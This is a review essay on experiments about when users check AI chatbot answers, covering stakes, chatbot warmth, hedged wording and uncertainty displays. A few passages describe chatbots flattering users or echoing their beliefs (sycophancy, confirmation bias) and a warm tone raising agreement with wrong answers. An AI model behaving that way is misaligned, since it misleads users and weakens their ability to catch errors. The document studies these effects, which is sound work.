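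Surveys also record what people intend to do or think they usually do. Some participants in the German-language survey said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted to relying on its summaries uncritically. An interviewee told Warren and colleagues that she would click on a source, then added that she probably wouldn't if she were in a rush. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several AI systems, found that rates of hovering over and clicking on references were below 25% on every system, although users were mostly satisfied with the answers. The gap between reported reading and logged clicks in the medical experiment is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

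People may misjudge the quality of their checks too. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80% of participants were confident that they could prove a solution correct, but only 47.8% of solutions were correct. People may also lower their standards as a task goes on. In research by Ackerman, people solving reasoning problems accepted answers they were less confident in when the problems took longer. Someone who sincerely says they check important answers may therefore stop before finding out whether an answer is correct.

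An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people the same answer in different tones, recording whether they check it and then asking why. If people check the confident version less but give the same reasons as everyone else, the tone has affected them without their mentioning it. Researchers can also test the reasons people do give by changing the stakes or the plausibility of an answer and seeing whether checking changes as people say it does.

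## Experiments on stakes, difficulty and surprising claims

Many people say they check an answer when a mistake would matter or when something about it seems wrong. Yazan and colleagues used browser logs to record what people did while answering questions. Each of the 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The page already showed a short chatbot answer with links to its sources, and participants could question the chatbot further or look elsewhere.

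The researchers chose at random which three questions got a wrong answer. On the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants, which several websites give by mistake. The researchers also gave each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to say more.

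### Who opened other pages

Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI page (one that did not belong to an AI tool) for each of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Only the other 54 checked some answers this way and not others. People mostly found these pages themselves instead of following the chatbot's links. The share who opened a non-AI page was almost the same for every question, between 54% and 56%.

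Yazan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates differences between people from differences between questions. The variance between people was 28.5, and the variance between questions was 0.00. By the usual conversion for this kind of model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors didn't explain.

In the same model, wrong answers prompted no more of these checks than right ones, but the estimate is imprecise. It depends mainly on 54 people, because the other 145 behaved the same way on all six questions and their responses provide almost no information about whether errors prompt checks. Under the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard error, someone with a 50% chance of checking a wrong answer could have anywhere from about a 38% to a 62% chance of checking a right one. The experiment could therefore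 have missed a moderate tendency to check wrong answers more often.

The chatbot's warmth did not predict checking either, but this result is even less certain because each person saw only one style. The data are compatible with anything from warmth cutting the odds of a check by 90% to tripling them.

Two ratings predicted whether people opened a non-AI page. People were more likely to open one if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question was harder for the chatbot. When their difficulty rating was about two points higher on the seven-point scale, the odds that they opened one were about 50% higher.

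These ratings may partly result from checking. Participants rated each question's difficulty after answering it, and rated their trust at the end of the task. Someone who found sources that disagreed with the chatbot could then have rated the question as harder for the chatbot and reported less trust in chatbots.

### Whether users or answers decide

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to check depends mainly on the user, not on the answer's properties. Their logs are strong evidence that people differ greatly in how much they check, but much weaker evidence that questions and answers matter little, because the six questions and their answers were so similar.

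All six questions asked for an obscure fact, and participants' average familiarity with the topics ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. The reward for a right answer was always the same. The chatbot's answers were all short and had working links, and the researchers removed words or links where needed to give the right and wrong versions a similar structure. This makes the comparison of right and wrong answers fairer, but leaves little variation in the features that might lead someone to check one answer and not another.

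Even people who pay close attention to the question could produce logs like these. Suppose two users follow the cost-benefit rule, but the first dislikes searching much more than the second. The first checks only answers that seem at least 50% likely to be wrong, while the second checks any that seem at least 5% likely to be wrong. If all six answers seem 20% likely to be wrong, the first user checks none and the second checks all six. If the apparent chance of an error ranged from 1% to 80% across the answers, both users would check some and accept others.

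The participants' own descriptions fit this possibility. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 said they checked under certain conditions, and only 33 said they always checked. Yet only 54 opened non-AI pages for some questions but not others. Some of the rest may have had a condition that all six questions met, or that none did. Others may have used another AI tool for their occasional checks.

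Perceived difficulty also complicates the conclusion, because it is a judgement about the question. Participants' average rating of how hard a question was for the chatbot ranged from 3.05 for one about plant biodiversity to 4.02 for one about an investment fund. The model does not show whether people checked the questions they thought were hard for the chatbot, or whether the people who checked most thought every question was hard for it. If the first is true, the question affects checking through how hard the user thinks it is.

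### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but people agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one. Other things being equal, someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have had about a 67% chance with the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers (*p* = 0.030), but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). There is therefore little reason to think that warmth matters only when the answer is wrong. A friendly tone may make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

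The researchers suggest that warmth influences people when they have to choose between conflicting sources. If so, a friendly tone could make a check less effective without preventing it. The experiment can't confirm this, because its estimate of warmth's effect on checking was too imprecise to rule out a large drop, and the extension did not record what people read. Participants also saw only a modest difference between the chatbots, rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66. Only seven people mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them described it as a negative.

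Opening more non-AI pages was not associated with better answers, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is partly because the researchers chose facts on which web sources conflict. For example, Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries supported the chatbot's wrong answer about plants. People who tended to consult other AI tools answered more accurately, but they did no better on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. Their accuracy may therefore be due to other traits of people who consult several AI tools rather than to the extra pages.

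### Higher stakes and wrong answers

Studies that raise the stakes have mostly measured whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they check it. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their maze experiments that a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and concluded that overreliance is partly a strategic choice.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar effect of payment in an experiment reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants solved seven reasoning problems like the bat-and-ball problem and could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

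In their third study, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the assistant on a problem, those without payment or feedback rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones, while those with both rejected 42.3% and 7.8%. The people with payment and feedback were therefore better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious of the assistant, though they still followed most of its wrong answers.

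Because the same group got both the money and the feedback, the study can't show how much each contributed. Feedback alone could have had a large effect by revealing that the assistant was often wrong. The study also provides little evidence about checking, because Shaw and Nave recorded only whether a participant's final answer followed the assistant's, not whether the participant had tested the assistant's answer by working through the problem. They told online participants not to use outside aids, which ruled out external checks for anyone who obeyed.

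A newer set of experiments separates the effect of money from that of feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In three of the studies, with 2,508 people in total, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, so they could win or lose up to $0.60, more than the basic payment of £0.30.

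The table gives the results for people who had access to AI advice. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, so there were no requests to count.

| | No stakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests for AI advice, out of six** | | |
| Study 2 | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Study 3 | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| **Questions answered correctly** | | |
| Study 2 | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 7% | 14% |
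| **Questions left unanswered** | | |
| Study 2 | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 1% | 7% |

People with money at stake asked for less advice and gave more right answers. Since everyone in the AI groups of Study 4 saw the advice, the improvement there must have come from people who didn't follow it. But the money closed only about a third of the gap between the AI groups and people without AI advice, who answered 27% of the questions correctly.

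Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the money led people to verify the advice. If the money had prompted successful searches, it should also have improved accuracy in the comparison groups, which had no AI advice. It raised their accuracy from 28% to 33% in Study 2 but did not improve it in Studies 3 and 4. Much of the improvement in the AI groups may therefore have come from people trusting their own memory over the AI, without checking the advice.

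Higher stakes can also make people rely more on wrong advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks. They diagnosed 40 pictures alone and then again with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, but could lose some of it if their accuracy fell below 90%.

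With AI support, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but followed more of the wrong recommendations. In the low-stakes group, a one-standard-deviation increase in decision time roughly tripled people's odds of keeping a correct diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. Johnson says that taking longer made people in the high-stakes group defer more to wrong advice, but judging by the published odds ratios, extra time made almost no difference in that group.

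Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own diagnosis may have deferred to the AI under pressure. Higher stakes justify checking only if a check can reveal the error. In the maze and reasoning tasks, people could check the AI's answer themselves, and higher rewards reduced overreliance in both. People judging unfamiliar symptoms may have had no reliable way to do so. However, the diagnosis experiment was small, and both groups gave the task a median importance rating of five out of five, so it is unclear how much the framing changed how high people felt the stakes were.

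Real consequences do not always stop people from following bad advice. In *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants received advice from an AI, and their payment depended on their decisions. They often followed the advice even when it conflicted with the available information or their own judgement, which harmed both them and others. This finding concerns reliance and doesn't show whether a larger possible loss would have led more people to check.

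### Difficult questions

A question can be hard for the user, hard for the assistant or hard to check, and a question that is hard in one way isn't always hard in the others. The capital of a distant country may be hard for a user to recall but easy for an assistant to give and easy to look up. With the film questions, by contrast, people who had seen a film might remember a detail that the AI got wrong, and a web search might not show who was right because Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen details that online text rarely mentions.

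Users don't seem very good at recognising which questions are hard for an assistant. When no money was at stake in the film experiments, people asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, although the advice was almost always wrong. They got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that it was wrong. In Study 2, their confidence in their answers averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI advice, who gave more right answers.

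In the browser-log experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether it was wrong or right. A difficulty rating about two points higher went with about 85% lower odds of agreeing with a wrong answer and about 79% lower odds of agreeing with a right one. As with checking, some participants may have rated the question as hard because they had already found a reason to disagree.

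Difficulty also affects whether an explanation helps people find errors. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that feature-based explanations, which show the parts of the input that influenced an AI's prediction, reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

In the maze experiments, by contrast, the highlighted path helped most in the hardest mazes, because it made wrong suggestions easy to spot. Knowing which features influenced a prediction helps only if the user knows which ones should have. How hard an answer is to check may therefore matter more than how hard it is to produce.

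Time pressure makes checking harder without changing the question. In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each reasoning problem. Among people who consulted the assistant, those without a time limit followed 80.3% of its right answers and 74.6% of its wrong ones. Those with the limit followed 67.4% of its right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones. The limit may have made people less selective, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even people without a limit followed most of the wrong answers, so lack of time can't be the only reason people follow them.

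### Claims that contradict a belief

An answer can seem surprising because it contradicts what the user believes, or it can just be unfamiliar. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will be surprised to read that it is Canberra. But if a user who has never heard of any city in Burkina Faso asks for its capital, the answer "Ouagadougou" contradicts nothing they believe. A false answer naming another of the country's cities would seem just as unfamiliar, so this user can't tell from unfamiliarity alone which answer needs checking.

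The browser-log experiment mostly tested unfamiliar claims, since participants knew little about any of the topics. Those who felt more familiar with a topic were no more likely to check, but they were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. They may have recognised a common mistake and taken it for knowledge. For example, someone who had read about elephants and mirrors would find "Asian elephants" more plausible than someone who had not. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common errors in search results, which makes this explanation more likely.

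A more direct test is to ask people for their own answer first. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of spoken AI advice about health symptoms, describes an earlier experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis of a fictional patient, then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. The experiment measured trust and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether people investigated the conflicting recommendations or just dismissed them.

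Some results suggest that people readily accept answers that go against their intuition. Shaw and Nave used reasoning problems whose right answers are counterintuitive. Yet in their first study, people who consulted the assistant rejected only 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 20.2% of its wrong ones. The counterintuitive answers may have made people look more closely at the assistant's explanation and see that it was correct. Or people may have had no firm answer of their own. Shaw and Nave did not record people's first answers or any checks in that study, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

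People may defer to the AI even when they could have answered correctly themselves. Without stakes, people in the film experiments answered 27.5% of the questions correctly with no AI advice and 9.2% with access to it. Some people must have given up a right answer, or never tried to recall it, because of the wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that advice that conflicts with a tentative belief would normally lower confidence, but access to the AI raised it.

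### Why errors that fit a belief escape

Checking the answers that contradict a belief is often sensible. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 200 wrong. A user has an opinion on every question and is right on 70% of them. The user checks every answer that contradicts their opinion and accepts the rest, and each check reveals whether the assistant was wrong.

If the user and the assistant make their mistakes independently, the user will disagree with 140 of the wrong answers and 240 of the right ones. The user therefore checks 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. In this case, an answer is also more likely to be right if the user agrees with it, since 10% of the answers that match the user's opinion are wrong, compared with 37% of those that contradict it.

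The rule works much worse when the user and the assistant share misconceptions. Suppose the user is still right about 70% of the questions but shares 150 of the assistant's 200 errors.

| | Wrong answers checked (of 200) | Right answers checked (of 800) | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 140 | 240 | 60 |
| Shared mistakes | 50 | 150 | 150 |

The user now checks wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones (25% versus 19%). The number of errors they miss rises from 60 to 150, although neither the user nor the assistant has become less accurate overall. The user has no reason to notice, because every missed error agrees with what they already thought.

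Users and language models may share mistakes because the models learn from text that contains common human misconceptions. The user's wording can also bring an answer closer to what they believe. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a chatbot may continue the user's line of reasoning even when the user asks it to disagree. When that happens, the answer partly reflects the user's belief, so its agreement with that belief is not independent evidence that it is right.

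Evidence is mixed on how much AI strengthens people's existing beliefs. In a classic reasoning task, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that using AI may increase confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites their result but says its own evidence should ease worries about AI that tells users what they want to hear.

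Beliefs can also influence how people check. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Elsweiler and colleagues (2025), which found that people verifying news stories favour search results that confirm their beliefs. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. A user who searches for a false claim because it surprised them may therefore end up believing it.

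## Experiments on hedged and confident wording

To test whether people check confident answers less, researchers can give them the same answer with and without a hedge. Kim and colleagues did this in their medical experiment. In July 2023, they asked Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search assistant, the eight questions and made each answer begin with "Yes" or "No". For some participants, they replaced the first word with a hedge in half of the answers.

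One group of 92 people saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and another group of 94 saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. A third group of 104 saw no hedges, and 114 people worked without the AI engine. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge for each participant, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

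| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the engine's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Reported reading linked sources | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | — |
| Opened a linked source (logged) | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.9% | — |

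First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, nonsignificant effects in the same directions. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in their use of sources.

### Hedges and checking

Comparing whole groups can understate a hedge's effect on checking, because half of the answers in the hedged groups had no hedge. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the hedged and unhedged answers that the same people saw. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the impersonal group, the figures were 26.9% and 19.2%, and the difference was not significant.

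This supports the claim that people check confident answers less, but only for self-reported searches. The logs show no such effect on link clicks. People in the first-person group opened a link for 9.9% of the hedged answers and 14.3% of the unhedged ones, a difference that was not significant.

Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 13 said the engine's uncertainty led them to search for themselves, and 11 said it led them to use the links. People who doubt an answer may also doubt its sources, which would explain why hedges increased reported searches but not clicks. In logged conversations, Biswas and Lin found a small association between hedges and checking an answer rather than challenging it.

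A pilot study found that hedges increased clicks on sources. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people trivia questions with answers from a customised version of ChatGPT. Participants could not search the web, so a "View Source" button was their only external way to check an answer. They pressed it for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others.

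The pilot is too small to show how large the effect is, and Sohn and colleagues report no significance tests. Some of their other results are also hard to reconcile. Half of the answers cited an unrelated page. If the published percentages are shares of all answers, people who did not open the source accepted about 99% of the answers with unrelated citations, but only 62% of those with matching ones. It is unclear how they could have told the two apart so well without seeing the cited page.

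### Reported reading and recorded clicks

In the medical experiment, the gap between the link reading that participants reported and the clicks that were logged is partly due to how the researchers calculated the percentages. The figures in the table are estimates from statistical models for a typical participant. If most people almost never open links and a few nearly always do, the typical participant's click rate is close to zero, even though the group as a whole opens many links.

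The raw averages show a smaller gap between how often people opened links and how often they reported relying on them. Across the groups with AI, people opened a link for 30.6% to 34.9% of the answers and reported relying on their own reading of the links for 64.2% to 71.6%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people misreported what they did and that others counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

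The estimated click rates also vary between statistical models. For the first-person group, the model that compares groups gives 7.2%, while the model that compares hedged with unhedged answers gives 9.9% and 14.3% for the same people. These figures are poor estimates of how often people open links. In addition, the main evidence that hedges increased checking relies on self-reported searches.

The wording of an answer affected searching much less than whether people had an AI answer at all. A first-person hedge raised reported searching by 11 percentage points, while reported searching was 74 points higher among people without AI answers than among those who saw unhedged ones. But people without AI answers were searching to find an answer rather than check one, so the 74-point gap doesn't measure how many checks the AI answers prevented.

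### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also examined how hedges affected final answers when the engine was right and when it was wrong. The table gives the share of correct final answers in the two groups that saw hedges.

| | Engine right | Engine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
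| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge made people more likely to reject the engine's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but the effect was larger for wrong answers. A hedge may have made people look more closely and notice other problems with the wrong answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the right and wrong answers were to different questions.

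On the questions the engine got wrong, even people who saw hedges were much less accurate than people without AI, who got 64.7% right.

The benefit also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose an assistant adds impersonal hedges to 1,000 answers chosen at random and people react as they did in the experiment. If half of the answers are wrong, the hedges lead to about 76 more correct final answers where the assistant was wrong and 59 fewer where it was right. If only 5% are wrong, the gain is about 8 correct answers and the loss is about 111.

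First-person hedges cause fewer errors than impersonal ones when the assistant is right. If half of the assistant's answers are wrong, first-person hedges produce about 42 more correct final answers where the assistant was wrong and 15 fewer where it was right. If 5% are wrong, they produce about 4 more and 29 fewer. On these numbers, first-person hedges placed at random improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the answers are wrong, compared with about 43% for impersonal hedges.

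These figures are only a rough guide, because people might react differently to an assistant that was usually right. But they show that results from an experiment in which half the answers were wrong may not apply to an accurate assistant. An assistant that mainly hedged its wrong answers would do much better than one that hedged at random.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. They cite earlier findings that people engage more with first-person messages.

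In a direct comparison, the two hedged groups differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the engine, not in agreement, accuracy or source use. Willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale in the first-person group, 3.36 in the impersonal group and 3.25 in the group without hedges. If one hedge has a significant effect and the other doesn't, that doesn't show that the first works better.

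Within each group, however, agreement with the hedged answer fell more when the hedge was impersonal. It fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with an impersonal hedge, which was statistically significant, and from 79.5% to 73.4% with a first-person hedge, which was not.

One possible explanation is that first-person hedges make people doubt the engine in general, while impersonal hedges make them doubt only the hedged answer. People in the first-person group would then doubt unhedged answers too, so the difference between hedged and unhedged answers would be smaller in that group. The group's lower willingness to use the engine fits this explanation. One participant in the group called the engine "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it.

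Participants also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often said that the engine had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard (51.5% versus 41.3%).

In the cost-benefit theory, a hedge that suggests the assistant is unreliable raises the user's estimate of *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong. A hedge that suggests the evidence is unclear may also lower *d*, the chance that a check would reveal the error, because other sources might be just as unclear. As this would predict, reported searches increased more with first-person hedges (11 percentage points, compared with 8), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

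A few participants saw the hedges as a way to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human and thoughtful. People who think a hedge is there to avoid liability have little reason to treat it as a sign that a particular answer may be wrong. Kim and colleagues also warn that bad actors could use hedges to make false claims more persuasive.

### Whether hedges make other answers look safer

If an assistant hedges some answers, users may check its unhedged answers less. One participant in the first-person group reasoned, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

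To test this, an experiment should compare unhedged answers from an assistant that sometimes hedges with the same answers from an assistant that never does. None of the experiments described here did this, but the medical experiment allows a rough comparison because the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups and randomly chose which answers to hedge.

| | Assistant never hedges | Unhedged answers, first-person group | Unhedged answers, impersonal group |
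|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the engine's | 80.9% | 79.5% | 84.7% |
| Reported own web search | 19.1% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| Confidence in the engine's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Correct final answer when the engine was wrong | 33.0% | 43.6% | 32.8% |

People who saw first-person hedges reported slightly more searching when an answer was unhedged than people who never saw a hedge, and they caught more of the wrong unhedged answers. This fits the idea that first-person hedges create doubt about the assistant as a whole, and they did not appear to make unhedged answers look safer. In the impersonal group, agreement with unhedged answers was slightly higher than in the group without hedges, but reported searching was almost the same.

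The comparison is weak because the figures come from separate statistical models and the differences may be due to chance. Participants also saw only eight answers, half of them wrong, so they had little reason to think unhedged answers were safe. Someone who uses an assistant for months and finds most of its unhedged answers correct might come to check them less. The contrast between hedged and unhedged answers may also be stronger when an assistant hedges only occasionally than when it hedges half of its answers. A longer experiment could vary how often an assistant hedges and how well the hedges match its errors, then measure how often people check its unhedged answers.

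### Displaying uncertainty with numbers and colours

An interface can also show uncertainty separately from the answer's wording. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays with medical questions similar to those in the earlier experiment. They generated the answers with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned 48 people to each display and 48 to a group with no display.

The whole-answer display was a bar with a single percentage for the model's uncertainty. The step-level display was a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each part. The word-level display shaded words in red, darker for greater uncertainty. Participants could set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words were shaded.

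The researchers got the whole-answer and step-level percentages by asking the model how uncertain it was. For individual words, they used the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote the answer. A high probability means the word was likely in that position, not necessarily that the claim was true, so a fluent false sentence may have very little shading.

The researchers did not select answers for which the displays were accurate. The whole-answer display showed 87% uncertainty beside a wrong answer about when US regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma, but only 42% beside a wrong answer claiming that blood clots in deep veins are a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. A user who checked only answers with at least 50% uncertainty would have missed the second error.

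| | No display | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer was correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The word-level display significantly raised agreement with the model. The whole-answer and step-level displays did not, but both significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took.

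Only the step-level display significantly reduced external checking. In the statistical model comparing the four groups, people with this display clicked links for 31.8% of the answers, compared with 55.7% for people without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to report basing their final answer on the AI's answer (74.3% versus 67.5%).

People without any display checked quite often. Many participants said they checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes, and some mentioned wrong answers they had received before. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays had less effect because participants were already sceptical. Almost all participants had a university degree, so they may have been more sceptical than most users.

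### How a display can replace a check

An uncertainty display can reduce checking by giving people another way to judge an answer. Suppose a user thinks every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and checks an answer when that chance is above 6.25%, the threshold in the train example. Without a display, the user checks every answer. If a display shows a 3% chance of error beside some answers and 30% beside others, the user checks only those marked 30%.

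If the percentages are accurate, the user avoids many unnecessary checks. If they are unrelated to the actual errors, the unchecked answers are as likely to be wrong as the others, and the user misses errors they might otherwise have caught.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the step-level display as "internal verification" instead of checking elsewhere. Like checking within the conversation, this relies on the system that produced the error. Afterwards, 12 people in the step-level group said they had not verified the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word-level group. One person in the step-level group saw no need to because the AI had already summarised the key information.

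The display may also have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent on sources. Reading a diagram of arguments takes effort, but the step-level group took about as long as the others. They might have stopped when they felt they had done enough work, even though they had opened fewer pages.

It is also unclear whether the uncertainty percentages caused the drop in checking. The diagram set out arguments for and against the model's answer, so it explained the answer as well as showing uncertainty. No group saw the diagram without the percentages, so the diagram alone might have reduced checking just as much by making the model's reasoning look thorough.

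The same problem affects any comparison between levels of detail. The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer, but also in how they calculated uncertainty and how they looked on the screen. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level needs its own methods in practice. Other displays with the same level of detail might therefore have different effects from the three they tested.

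### Which checks the step-level display prevented

The experiment also recorded checks of right and wrong answers separately. All four groups saw the same questions, so it is fair to compare the groups on the wrong answers alone. The table gives the paper's estimates for right and wrong answers.

| | Link clicks, right answers | Link clicks, wrong answers | Web searches, right answers | Web searches, wrong answers |
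|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 39.3% | 85.1% | 26.5% | 33.2% |
| Whole answer | 47.5% | 66.7% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Each step | 20.2% | 36.6% | 14.8% | 31.6% |
| Each word | 37.6% | 60.8% | 35.4% | 37.2% |

The step-level display reduced web searches mostly for right answers, from 26.5% to 14.8%, and hardly changed searches for wrong answers. That change alone would save effort without much risk. But the display also reduced link clicks for both, with a larger drop for wrong answers, from 85.1% to 36.6%, which would make people more likely to miss errors.

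The link figures are the less reliable of the two. The 95% confidence interval for the 85.1% figure extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of answers. The figures may count clicks, with some people opening several links for one answer. The paper's text also gives lower estimates for the step-level group (11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones). It reports no significant difference between right and wrong answers in the group without a display, although the table shows a very large one.

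In all of these figures, the step-level group opened links less often, but the figures don't show how many useful checks it skipped. Accuracy barely changed, probably because checking these questions often failed. One participant described carefully verifying the answers through web searches and feeling very confident, but answered only half of the questions correctly. The same drop in checking could do much more harm on questions where checks usually reveal the error.

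The displays may also have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a display, people's confidence in the AI averaged 4.20 out of 5 for right answers and 2.80 for wrong ones. With the step-level display, the averages were 3.72 and 3.15. People in the other two display groups also had more confidence in wrong answers and less in right ones than people without a display. However, Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the gap between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones.

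The word-level display had a clearer side effect, raising agreement with wrong answers from 47.2% to 58.3% and with right ones from 82.0% to 88.1%. A display meant to encourage caution may therefore reassure people if most of an answer is unshaded. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but others called it distracting "visual noise".

### Stronger and weaker wording

Most of this evidence compares answers that express uncertainty with answers that don't, so it doesn't show what happens when an assistant sounds more confident than usual. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with each of a wide range of opening phrases.

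| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrase "I would answer it's" is probably the closest to neutral. Compared with that phrase, "I am certain it's" raised reliance by 28 percentage points, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" lowered reliance by 64 points. The doubtful phrase had more than twice the effect of the confident one, partly because reliance on the neutral phrase was already high.

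Some phrases that sound confident may also work as mild hedges. People relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" less often than on the neutral phrase. But every reported percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgements. Small differences between phrases could easily be due to chance.

These phrases were also stronger than the hedges in the medical experiment. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" states doubt and presents the answer as a guess, and almost nobody relied on it. In the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73.4% of answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers then gave a full explanation with sources, which may have made up for the doubtful opening. Some people may also have reached the same answer through their own research.

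Strong hedges could reduce checking if people ignore the answer instead, as the cost-benefit theory predicts, but reliance rates can't show whether this happens. *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), by Xu, Song and Lee, gives some reason to prefer moderate hedges. In the study, 156 people received advice from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty while they played Codenames, a game in which players work out which words a clue refers to.

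Medium uncertainty gave the best results on every measure, whether or not the AI's advice was accurate. People may follow bad advice when the wording is very confident and ignore good advice when it is very doubtful. The experiment supports moderate wording for making decisions with an AI. It doesn't show that moderate wording leads people to check more, because Codenames players have no source where they can look up the right words.

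Research on hedging often doesn't measure whether people check answers. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies how to help users handle uncertainty in long answers, reviews earlier findings on what verbal uncertainty can change. It lists trust, confidence, perceived accuracy, reliance, agreement, decisions and task performance, but not checking.

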